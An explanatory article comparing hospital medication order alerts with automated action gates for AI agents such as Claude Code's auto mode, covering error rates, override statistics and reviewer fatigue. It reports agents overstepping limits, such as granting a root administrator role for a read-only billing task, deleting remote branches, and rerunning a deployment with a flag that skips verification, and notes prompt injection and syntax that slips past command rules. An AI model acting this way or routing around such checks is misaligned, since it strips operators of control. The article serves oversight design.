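# Checking AI agents' actions against the stated task: lessons from medication order alerts

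## What medication order alerts and agent action gates do

A medication order alert is a warning that hospital or clinic software shows while a clinician is ordering a drug, if the order appears to conflict with something in the patient's record. An action gate is an automated check on an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files or calling other software. The gate examines an action before it runs and allows it, blocks it or asks a person. Both check individual steps just before they take effect, and both have to pick out a few harmful steps among many harmless ones.

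Hospitals have decades of experience with such checks, much of it discouraging. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on the patient safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports that clinicians dismiss most of the warnings. Gates for agents are far newer, and the one with the fullest public documentation dates from March 2026. People who build gates can learn from the medical evidence only as far as the two kinds of check are alike, so this section describes how each one works.

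### How the software checks an order

Clinicians enter orders for drugs and tests in a computerized provider order entry (CPOE) system, which sends them directly to the pharmacy or laboratory. By itself, CPOE mainly makes orders legible and complete. A component that usually accompanies it, clinical decision support, checks the orders. According to PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), this component suggests default doses, and fuller versions compare the order with the patient's allergies, other drugs and laboratory results. For example, it might warn a clinician who orders a drug that can damage the kidneys for a patient whose blood tests already show poor kidney function. The most sophisticated systems also detect omissions, such as a missing order for clot prevention after a joint replacement. The systematic review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient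 Outcomes* covers 69 studies, in which most alerts interrupted the prescriber and concerned a laboratory result, a dose range, another drug or a medical condition.

The rule behind an interaction alert is simple. Chazard, Boudry and colleagues (2021), in *Towards The Automated, Empirical Filtering of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, describe it as a pair of drugs and a possible outcome: whenever both drugs are present, the alert appears. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied a system of this kind in 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. When a clinician ordered a drug, the software compared it with the patient's list of active medications, using about 5,000 interaction rules. A match led to one of three responses:

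- At level 1, for life-threatening combinations, the clinician had to discontinue the interacting drug before going on. This is a hard stop, an alert that nobody can dismiss at the point where it appears.
- At level 2, for combinations likely to cause serious injury, the clinician could cancel the order or override the alert, which means going ahead despite it. An override required a reason from a short list.
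- At level 3, for less serious combinations, the software displayed a notice without interrupting.

A patient on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, develops a urinary tract infection. Doctors adjust the warfarin dose using a blood measure called the international normalized ratio (INR), which should stay between 2 and 3 for most patients. A higher value means a greater risk of bleeding. The prescriber picks trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic commonly used for such infections that can strengthen warfarin's effect. In a study of 134,637 older patients on long-term warfarin, summarized in NEJM Clinician, those hospitalized with bleeding in the upper digestive tract had nearly four times the odds of having received this antibiotic as matched controls (adjusted odds ratio 3.84). Amoxicillin, another antibiotic, showed no significant association.

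The software finds warfarin on the medication list, matches the pair to a rule and shows an alert, which was level 2 in the system that Slight and colleagues studied. The prescriber may cancel the order and choose a different antibiotic, or override the alert, select "Will monitor as recommended" and order an INR test from the same screen. Other reasons on the list were that the patient had already tolerated the combination, that the dose would change, or that no reasonable alternative existed. Any of these reasons can be sound, but the rule can't be used to check them because it contains only two drug names and an outcome. An override counts as appropriate if experts who later review the patient's record judge that it was right. The order then goes to a pharmacist, who checks again for interactions and allergies before releasing the drug.

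### How a gate handles an action

To delete a file or open an account, a language model must produce a structured request, known as a tool call, that names an operation and its inputs. Other software then runs the operation and returns the result to the model, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. A gate can therefore check the request before the operation runs.

The operator is the person who gave the agent its task and answers its requests for approval. The stated task is what the operator asked for in words, including any limits set along the way.

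In the simplest arrangement, the gate asks the operator to approve most consequential actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, does this in its manual mode. The prompt shows the command and a short description, and the operator can approve it once, approve it and not be asked about that command again, or refuse. Operators can also write standing rules that allow, deny or always ask about certain actions. According to Anthropic, the software around the model enforces these rules, so an instruction to the model cannot loosen them.

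Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of the prompts with the judgement of a second model, a classifier. Anthropic released it as a research preview on March 24, 2026 and made it generally available on July 10, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Current versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan. Auto mode is the best documented gate because Anthropic has published its order of decisions, its default block rules and several measurements of its errors, though Anthropic ran or commissioned those measurements itself. OpenAI released a comparable gate for its Codex agent in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues,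 2026) describes how a separate agent approves or denies actions that would cross the boundary of the sandbox, the restricted space in which Codex works.

In auto mode, each action goes through a fixed sequence of steps, and the first step that applies decides the outcome. The operator's rules come first. Next, the gate approves read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory, with a few exceptions. Everything else goes to the classifier. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and continues with the task. The operator sees a prompt when a standing rule requires one or when blocks accumulate, and the agent may also ask for guidance.

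The August announcement describes an incident inside Anthropic that illustrates the sequence. A user had asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent proposed a cloud role (a named set of permissions) with full administrative control at the root of the account. This would have completed the task, since the role lets its holder read the bills, but it would also have given the holder control of everything else in the account.

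In the sequence Anthropic documents, the classifier has to judge this action unless a standing rule covers it, because it is neither a read nor a local file edit. The default block list includes granting access permissions. An operator can lift such a block by naming the action and what makes it dangerous, but this operator had said "read-only" and "billing", and the role went far beyond that. Auto mode blocked the grant because of that mismatch. The same command could have been appropriate if the operator had explicitly asked for a root administrator. In this incident and two others that Anthropic describes, the agent then found a safer path or checked with the user.

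### Why an agent takes a wrong action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, gives four causes.

The first cause is overeagerness, in which the agent understands the goal but takes a step towards it that the operator did not authorize. In one example, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The second is an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges what the step will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test one. The third is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, a file or a program's output and the agent follows them. The fourth is a model that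 pursues its own aims. Anthropic wrote in March that it did not see this in practice, though it tests each model for it before release.

The billing incident could belong to either of the first two cases. The agent may have taken the broad role because it was convenient, or it may have misread what the role conferred, and Anthropic does not report which. Blocking is the right response in all four cases, so the gate does not have to identify the cause. The cause probably matters more after the block. An agent that made a mistake can use the reason for the block to correct itself, whereas an agent under an attacker's instructions may use it to look for a way around the gate.

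Medication alerts address a narrower set of causes. PSNet attributes errors in ordering and transcribing to poor handwriting, ambiguous abbreviations and gaps in the clinician's knowledge, so the errors are honest mistakes. A warning that can be dismissed makes sense for a prescriber who shares the software designers' aim and would want to know about a mistake, but it offers little protection when the recipient has a different aim.

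### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The order corresponds to the agent's action, and the patient's record corresponds to the agent's environment, which includes files, accounts, servers and the permissions attached to them. An override corresponds to an approval, since in each case a person lets a flagged step go ahead. Both are very common. By Anthropic's count, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The indication, or medical reason for an order, corresponds to the stated task.

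That last pairing is the loosest, because a typical medication check compares an order with the patient's state, while a gate has to compare an action with both the state of the environment and someone's instructions. In the warfarin example, two drug names were enough to trigger the alert, without any reference to the infection, whereas the billing decision depended on what the operator had asked for.

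Overrides and approvals also come from people in different positions. A prescriber overrides an alert on their own order. They know why they chose the drug, and they may know things that the software does not. In a few of the overrides that Slight and colleagues examined, the clinician explained that the patient no longer took one of the two drugs. An operator approves a step that a program chose, based on a command and a one-line description, and may not have followed the long stretch of work that led to it. The operator has less pride invested in the step but also knows much less about it. In this respect, the operator is more like a pharmacist, who checks an order that somebody else wrote.

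A gate that blocks one command may not prevent the result, because the agent can keep trying other routes immediately and with almost no effort. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with a flag that skips verification. Clinicians also work around safety features, as PSNet reports, but doing so takes them time and effort.

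The same persistence makes a mistaken block less harmful, because the agent usually loses one attempt and then finds an acceptable alternative. In medicine, a mistaken block can hurt someone. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* includes a study in which a nearly hard stop on the warfarin pair delayed urgent treatment for four patients. The medical evidence therefore probably makes mistaken blocks look more harmful than they are in most agent work.

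Medication ordering has no real equivalent of prompt injection. A medication list may be out of date, but it does not contain commands that a prescriber will obey. More patient data therefore tends to improve a medication check. Additional documents can help an action gate too, but an attacker might use any of them to influence its decision. For this reason, auto mode withholds the results of the agent's tool calls from its classifier, which means the classifier also lacks some useful facts.

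Medication orders are also easier to recognize than an agent's actions. A drug has a catalogue entry, so a rule about it matches whenever a prescriber selects it. An agent's commands are free text, and the same operation can be written in many ways. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a rule against commands that begin with "git push", which send code to a shared server. The rule misses "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Fixed rules like those for medication orders can therefore check only some of an agent's actions, and a model has to judge the rest.

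### The error rates

A check can flag something harmless or let something harmful through. The table defines the rates for both errors and a third measure that depends on them. In the example, an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful, and the gate flags 8 of the harmful actions and 100 of the harmless ones.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of harmless actions or orders that the check flags | 100 of 9,990, or 1% |
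| Miss rate (false negative rate) | Share of harmful actions or orders that the check lets through | 2 of 10, or 20% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flags that are correct | 8 of 108, or 7% |

For a given check, lowering one of the first two rates usually raises the other. A stricter setting misses less but flags more harmless actions.

The positive predictive value depends on how common harmful actions are as well as on the gate's error rates. It equals *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*], where *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *m* is the miss rate and *f* is the false positive rate. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 actions were harmful instead of 10, and that the gate kept the same error rates. It would then raise 80 correct flags and 99 false ones, and its positive predictive value would increase from 7% to about 45%. When harmful actions are rare, most flags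 are wrong even with a false positive rate of 1%.

The override rate is the share of alerts that clinicians override. It measures how people responded to the flags, not whether the flags were correct. In the first example, a reviewer who judged every flag perfectly would still override 100 of the 108, a rate of 93%.

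## What override rates can and cannot show

The override rate is the most quoted figure in research on medication alerts, probably because it is so easy to obtain. Ordering software logs every alert and every dismissal, whereas finding out whether a dismissal was right takes an expert and the patient's record. Owners of action gates can likewise count approved prompts from their logs. But the rate is a poor measure of a check because it depends both on how often the check is wrong and on how carefully people read, and nobody can separate the two from the rate alone.

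### What the reviews report

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of many kinds of alert, with average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 34 studies of interaction alerts alone and found rates from 55% to 98%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated a pooled override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%).

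Override rates vary partly because studies count differently. Villa Zapata and colleagues list two Massachusetts studies with 24,849 alerts each over 36 months, one with an override rate of 60% and the other 55%. One is the primary care study by Slight and colleagues, and the other almost certainly counted the same alerts by a different rule. Copying errors add to the variation. Poly and colleagues in one place give the Slight study an override rate of 53.4%, but the actual rate was 60.2%. In the original paper, 53.4% is the share of sampled overrides that involved ten common pairs of drug classes. These problems don't change the broad finding that prescribers dismiss most alerts, but they make a difference of five percentage points between two hospitals, or between a hospital and an agent, hard to interpret.

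Poly and colleagues also collected expert judgements of whether the overrides were appropriate. Across studies, reviewers approved of between 29.4% and 100% of them, and the share varied with the type of alert:

| Alert type | Override rate | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63.4% to 100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3% to 95.6% | 0% to 95% |
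| Dose | 82% to 96.8% | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2.1% to 87.1% | 14.3% to 57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4% to 97.1% | 27% to 87.5% |

Prescribers overrode kidney alerts at least as often as allergy alerts. Reviewers mostly agreed with the allergy overrides, but in some studies they disagreed with most of the kidney overrides. A hospital that switched off the most overridden alerts first would therefore lose kidney warnings that deserved a response. The extremes in the table need some care because the 0% for interactions comes from a study with only 15 such overrides, by Villa Zapata and colleagues' count.

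Nearly identical override rates can go with opposite verdicts on whether the overrides were appropriate. In *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020) examined about 16,000 interaction alerts at a US academic health center that had recently installed a commercial ordering system. For the most dangerous drug pairs, which experts had earlier designated as hard stops, prescribers overrode 87.3% of alerts. Reviewers considered only one of these 193 overrides appropriate. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022) reported that prescribers at the university hospitals in Leuven, Belgium, overrode 88.2% of 38,409 very severe interaction alerts. Pharmacists there made a recommendation to the prescriber in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. The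 two studies judged overrides by different standards, and a pharmacist on duty may accept a combination that a written criterion rules out.

Edrees and colleagues also report that 45.4% of overrides were appropriate overall, a figure that is easy to misread because of how the overrides were sampled. Their reviewers read every override of the most dangerous pairs but only 371 of the 15,125 overrides of other high-priority pairs, and judged 68.7% of those 371 appropriate. The most dangerous pairs made up a third of the sample but only about 1% of all overrides. Weighting each group by its true size raises the overall figure to roughly 68%. Both figures are correct, but neither shows that almost all overrides of the most dangerous pairs were inappropriate.

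### How reviewers judge an override

An expert's judgment of whether an override was appropriate is better evidence than the override itself, but it depends on the criteria. According to Poly and colleagues, the teams drew up criteria for each type of alert from guidelines and clinical experience, then compared the prescriber's stated reason and the chart with them. Agreement between reviewers was high, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.97 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). This means the reviewers applied the criteria consistently, but it does not establish that the criteria were right. Two studies in the review cover the same three years and share an author, yet reviewers judged 12% of drug interaction overrides appropriate in one and 68% in the other.

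The 68% comes from Slight and colleagues, who judged 338 of 496 sampled overrides appropriate. They ranked prescribers who had received at least 20 alerts by override rate, took the top 62 and drew eight overrides from each. The result therefore describes the prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and it may be too low or too high for everyone else.

The reviewers then checked whether prescribers had done what they said they would. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the prescriber had selected "Will monitor as recommended", but the reviewers found the monitoring in the chart for only 43 of them. Across all override reasons, prescribers carried out the intended action in 214 of the 338 appropriate overrides. If an override counts as appropriate only when the prescriber also followed through, the appropriate share falls from 68% to 43% (214 of 496).

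*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* compared ten sites and found 177 different override reasons. Three categories accounted for 78% of overrides: the prescriber would monitor or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. Many of the reasons commit the prescriber to a later step, but the alert does nothing to make that step happen. Similarly, an operator checking an AI agent's actions may approve a change to a database intending to make a backup first, and the log will show a sensible approval even if the operator never makes the backup.

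### Why a careful reviewer approves almost everything

When harmful actions are rare, even a perfect reviewer overrides most flags (93% in the earlier example), so a high override rate does not by itself show negligence. How much the override rate can show about the reviewer depends on the check's false positive rate.

The table compares two gates that each check 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and catch 9 of the 10.

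| | False positive rate 5% | False positive rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| False flags | About 500 | About 50 |
| Correct flags | 9 | 9 |
| Positive predictive value | 1.8% | 15% |
| Approval rate of a perfect reviewer | 98% | 85% |
| Approval rate of someone who approves everything | 100% | 100% |

At the higher false positive rate, the override rates of the best possible reviewer and one who adds nothing differ by less than two percentage points. In practice that gap is too small to detect, because people also refuse harmless actions when they change their minds or would rather do the step another way.

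Let *v* be the positive predictive value, and let *h* and *s* be the shares of harmful and harmless flags that the reviewer approves. The approval rate is then *vh* + (1 − *v*)*s*. The owner of the gate wants to know *h*, but when *v* is 1.8% the approval rate depends almost entirely on *s*. Suppose two reviewers each face the 509 flags from the gate with the 5% rate. One refuses all 9 harmful actions and 6 harmless ones. The other approves all 9 harmful actions and refuses 15 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of the flags.

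Cutting false positives tenfold reduces the number of flags the operator has to read from 509 to about 59. It also makes the approval rate useful for telling a careful reviewer from a careless one, because their rates now differ by 15 points. An owner who sees 99% approval after the cut has good reason to worry, whereas the same rate means very little when there are ten times as many false positives.

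Real medication alerts can resemble the right-hand column. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025), pairs of pharmacists checked 647 alerts from Erlangen University Hospital in Germany, nearly all of which the software had graded severe. They found 535 correct in content, but only 105 of those were also relevant to the patient. For example, one alert warned that candesartan and spironolactone, two drugs for blood pressure and heart disease, can together raise potassium to dangerous levels. That is true, but it is irrelevant on the day if the patient's potassium is normal. A prescriber with flawless judgement would have overridden 84% of the 647 alerts, slightly more than the pooled override rate of 79.8%.

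That coincidence does not rule out inattention, because prescribers could dismiss as many alerts as they should but choose the wrong ones, as Edrees and colleagues found with the most dangerous pairs. Some alerting systems are also less noisy than Erlangen's. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the agency that runs PSNet, reports that positive predictive values vary tenfold with the type of alert and the setting, and are higher when alerts use data about the individual patient.

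### What Claude Code's approval figures support

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic says most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it also takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve commands without reviewing each one. It contrasts this with the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which users reject 39% of the time.

The 97% approval rate alone does not support that reading. Manual mode does not single out suspicious actions, so harmful ones should be about as rare among its prompts as among consequential actions generally. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would refuse 0.1% of them. Users refuse 3%, thirty times as many, so at that rate most refusals must be for reasons other than harm. The one-in-1,000 figure is only illustrative, because nobody has published the true proportion of harmful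 prompts.

The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users push back when Claude Code presents something they want to change, which is evidence against the idea that they will approve anything. But users decide different things when they review a plan and when they answer a permission prompt. A plan can be unsatisfactory in many harmless ways, and rejecting it is a natural way to ask for a better one. A user who read every plan and every prompt with full attention could easily reject 39% of the plans and 3% of the commands. Anthropic does not report why users rejected plans, so the figure also does not show whether reviewing plans catches harmful steps.

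Users' settings are a stronger sign of trouble than a high approval rate among people who still see the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to let almost any program run. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. These users had decided that the prompts were not worth their time. The 97% excludes commands that someone has permanently allowed, because they no longer produce a prompt to approve.

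Researchers can show inattention directly only if they know which prompts were dangerous. Anthropic planted a dangerous command in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, and most of them approved it. That result supports Anthropic's conclusion about habitual clicking, regardless of the approval rate in ordinary use.

Blocking rates can be misread in the same way. Anthropic reports that about 10% of recent sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a denial by auto mode's classifier, and calls this evidence that the classifier is doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks. But the 10% figure doesn't show whether the denials were correct.

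### Whether order checks reduce errors and harm

A high override rate does not show whether a check is worth having, because prescribers could dismiss 90% of alerts while the other 10% saved lives. Medicine has direct evidence on whether alerts help, but it gets weaker as the outcomes measured move from prescribing decisions to patients' health.

AHRQ rates the evidence as moderate that order entry with decision support reduces medication errors, and as low that it prevents adverse drug events, meaning injuries from drug treatment. Most of the underlying studies compared a hospital before and after installation, usually starting from paper or ordinary care and often with no control group. Some of the improvement may therefore come from legible, complete orders rather than alerts. The evidence rated moderate includes a meta-analysis of two studies that estimated the odds of an error were 26%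 lower than with paper, but its confidence interval ran from 69% lower to 79% higher. The evidence for improving an existing system is firmer. Better decision support reduced the odds of an error by 15% compared with the standard kind, with a confidence interval of 3% to 26%.

The review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* is more favorable. Of its 69 studies, 58 reported better prescribing. Improvement was less common in the randomized trials (8 of 13) than in studies with other designs (50 of 56). Only 10 or 11 studies measured patient outcomes (the abstract and the text disagree), and 7 found a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage. Results also depended on the type of alert. Alerts that used laboratory results improved prescribing in 9 of 11 studies, while interaction alerts did so in 5 of 10. These totals probably overstate the benefit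 of alerts, because they count a weak before-and-after study the same as a good trial and because studies with positive results are more likely to be published.

Drug interaction alerts have been studied most closely, but the evidence doesn't establish that they prevent the adverse interactions they target. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found only seven randomized trials and one prospective cohort study since 1990, with 43,413 patients in total. The alerts influenced prescribing, with an odds ratio of 2.08. For the targeted adverse interactions, the odds ratio was 0.86 with a confidence interval of 0.56 to 1.34, which is compatible with a useful reduction, no effect or an increase.

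A large controlled study in Australia supports the same conclusion. In *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, Baysari, Li and colleagues followed five hospitals as they moved to electronic records, two with interaction alerts and three without. Pharmacists reviewed more than 2,000 patient charts from six months before and six months after the change. They identified 37,229 potential interactions, 200 of which (0.5%) harmed a patient. The alerts made no significant difference to harm or to the number of clinically relevant interactions, meaning those that could plausibly hurt the particular patient.

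A second analysis of the same hospitals is perhaps the most useful study here for anyone building a gate. Young, Baysari and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic medical record-integrated opioid-related drug-drug interaction alerts and associated harm*, studied 1,144 patients who had received opioids. Where alerts were active, the odds that a patient had any potential opioid interaction fell by 45%, but the odds of a clinically relevant one did not fall (odds ratio 1.06, interval 0.72 to 1.55). Prescribers apparently avoided more of the combinations that triggered alerts but not more of the clinically relevant ones, so a hospital that tracked only how often its rules fired would have counted the alerts as a success.

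The opioid analysis recorded harm in only 11 patients, far too few to detect a modest benefit, and its interval for clinically relevant interactions is consistent with a reduction of more than a quarter. In Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*, Baysari still advises against turning interaction alerts on unless some smarter technology selects them. She also says her team had a lot of trouble finding hospitals willing to leave the alerts off, because everyone assumed they worked. That reluctance may be one reason controlled studies are so scarce.

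*Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, a summary from AONL, an organization of nursing leaders, describes a trial with a positive result. Researchers limited interaction alerts in nine intensive care units to combinations that carry a high risk in intensive care, and administrations of those combinations fell by 12%. The evidence as a whole therefore counts against broad interaction alerts in their usual form, but much less against checking orders at all.

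For agents, the closest thing to an outcome study is Anthropic's analysis of sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

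This is the right kind of measure, because it counts harm instead of clicks and excludes actions the user asked for. But the comparison is not controlled, because users chose their own mode, and people who choose auto mode may give their agents different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm per session in either mode. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be lower in auto mode even if the two modes were equally safe.

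### What a gate's owner should record

The approval rate is still worth logging, since a sudden change may mean that the agent, the rules or the operators have changed. To judge how well the gate works, its owner needs four other measures, all of which require someone to review cases.

To estimate the share of flags that are right, a reviewer takes a random sample of flags, reads enough of each session to understand the task, and decides whether the action was harmful or went beyond what the operator authorized. The reviewer should ask separately whether the flag was correct and whether it mattered, as the pharmacists in Erlangen did with alerts, because a false rule needs correcting, while a true but irrelevant one needs more facts about the situation. Results should be broken down by kind of action. In Erlangen, the share of alerts that mattered for the patient ranged from 9.1% to 40.9%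 between departments.

Flags can't be used to measure the share of harmful actions that the gate misses, so someone has to examine actions it let through. Bauer and colleagues could do so because pharmacists were reviewing each patient's medication anyway. Of the 244 interventions those pharmacists made, 158 had no corresponding alert. Some of these alerts were probably missing because the hospital had switched off 12 of the software's 19 types of check before the study.

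Random sampling is a slow way to find harmful actions that the gate has missed. In the worked example with a 5% false positive rate, the gate lets through about 9,500 actions, one of them harmful, and a reviewer who read 500 at random would have about a 5% chance of seeing it. It makes more sense to sample heavily from actions that could do serious damage, and then to weight the results by how common each kind of action is. Without that weighting, the overall figure will mislead, as the 45.4% from Edrees and colleagues does.

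Someone other than the approving operator should judge whether an approval was appropriate, using criteria written beforehand, and check whether any promised precaution was taken. The most dangerous actions need a separate figure, however few there are. Reviewing a sample of refusals is also useful, because an operator who refuses harmless actions lowers the approval rate without improving safety.

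The owner should count harm, such as deleted data, leaked secrets and outages, including harm from actions that an operator approved. A reasonable approval can still turn out badly. Among the overrides that Edrees and colleagues traced to a patient who received the drug, adverse drug events followed 4.3% of the appropriate ones and 9.4% of the inappropriate ones. A count of harm also needs a comparison, such as similar work under a different gate, and a very large number of actions. If an owner sees no harm in 10,000 independent actions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence.

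## How many requests a person can review well

Alert fatigue is a decline in how well people respond to alerts that deserve a response. Researchers attribute it either to the number of alerts or to their irrelevance. If operators have too many requests to read, the owner of an action gate should limit how many each one receives. But if operators have learned that requests are rarely worth reading, a limit helps only if it removes the irrelevant ones. Neither medicine nor research on agents has produced a limit that an owner could adopt as is, and in the largest experiment on agents, most people reviewed badly from the start.

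### What lowers clinicians' response rates

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. One is overload, in which clinicians lack the time or attention to pick out the relevant alerts. The other is desensitization, in which an alert loses its effect as clinicians see it month after month. The researchers treated irrelevant alerts as a source of overload but measured irrelevance separately from workload.

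The researchers analyzed the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of community health centers in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received 1,266,325 reminders, about matters such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The researchers measured workload by counting each clinician's patients and visits per year. They could not judge the relevance of more than a million reminders and alerts by hand, so they used repeats as a stand-in for irrelevant ones. A repeat was one that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Repeats made up about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts.

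The table compares clinicians who differed in one respect. A value of 0.70 means acceptance was 30% lower, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Difference between clinicians | Acceptance of reminders | Acceptance of drug alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more visits per year | 1.01 (1.00 to 1.02) | 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04) |
| One more reminder per visit | 0.70 (0.60 to 0.82) | 1.49 (1.03 to 2.17) |
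| One more drug alert per visit | 1.91 (1.39 to 2.64) | 1.39 (0.44 to 4.39) |
| Share of repeats 5 percentage points higher | 0.90 (0.86 to 0.95) | 0.84 (0.68 to 1.03) |

Busy clinicians accepted reminders as often as less busy ones. The acceptance rate fell as the number of reminders in a single visit rose, and as the share of repeated reminders rose. Neither decline appeared for drug alerts, but clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of those, so the rate had almost no room to fall.

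If acceptance drops 30% with each extra reminder, adding one could reduce the total number accepted. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. With one more, and acceptance 30% lower, that clinician would accept about 8% fewer reminders in total. This assumes that the extra reminders caused the drop, which an observational study cannot establish. However, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured factor explains this, such as patients who take many drugs.

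Neither the acceptance rate nor the override rate measures how carefully people read. After clinicians overrode a drug alert once, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. They could have been inattentive, or their first decision could have been sound.

The evidence on desensitization is mixed. Ancker and colleagues could follow only six new reminders over time, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one, a flu vaccination reminder. That decline probably reflects patients who had already had the vaccine elsewhere. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) followed 178 physicians who received an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, and found that responses fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, an 18-month study of one hospital, found that override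 rates rose more among doctors who received more alerts. Repetition probably reduces some responses, but the decline takes months.

*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia. They said a high volume of alerts was a problem only when the alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or when several arrived at once. Some said they became more careful after making a mistake or changing roles, but only for a while. One described clicking through alerts automatically when a colleague had told them to order the drug. Operators may do the same, because they also approve steps they didn't choose.

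### A definition of fatigue that researchers could test

Studies of alert fatigue seldom measure it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with an operational definition, a rule for deciding whether fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue, which assumes the link between alert volume and poor responses that researchers want to test. Most of the others counted alerts, overrides or acceptances, and only three of the 22 reported whether overrides were appropriate.

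Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after allowing for other influences. This is a hypothesis that nobody has yet validated. Its practical advantages over an override rate are that it counts only responses that were right or wrong by some outside standard, and that it separates people who have become worse at the task from people who were never good at it. Limiting requests can help the first group, but the second calls for another remedy, such as a clearer request or a different reviewer.

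The definition also helps avoid mistaking the cause of inappropriate overrides. Ray and colleagues suggest that if these overrides are concentrated in one type of alert, people may be misjudging that type because its design does not convey the danger. Cutting the total number of alerts would then do little to reduce them.

### An experiment with a planted command

Anthropic ran the experiment on permission prompts that comes closest to this standard. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same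 commands to auto mode.

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught a command. The remaining cells of this table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

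Adding the tester's judgement to auto mode's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that it allowed, which were the ones where a second opinion would have mattered. An owner who adds a person to back up the gate can't assume that the person will catch what the gate misses.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue in Ray and colleagues' sense, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. People who click quickly also reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the fall may reflect who was still being tested at that point.

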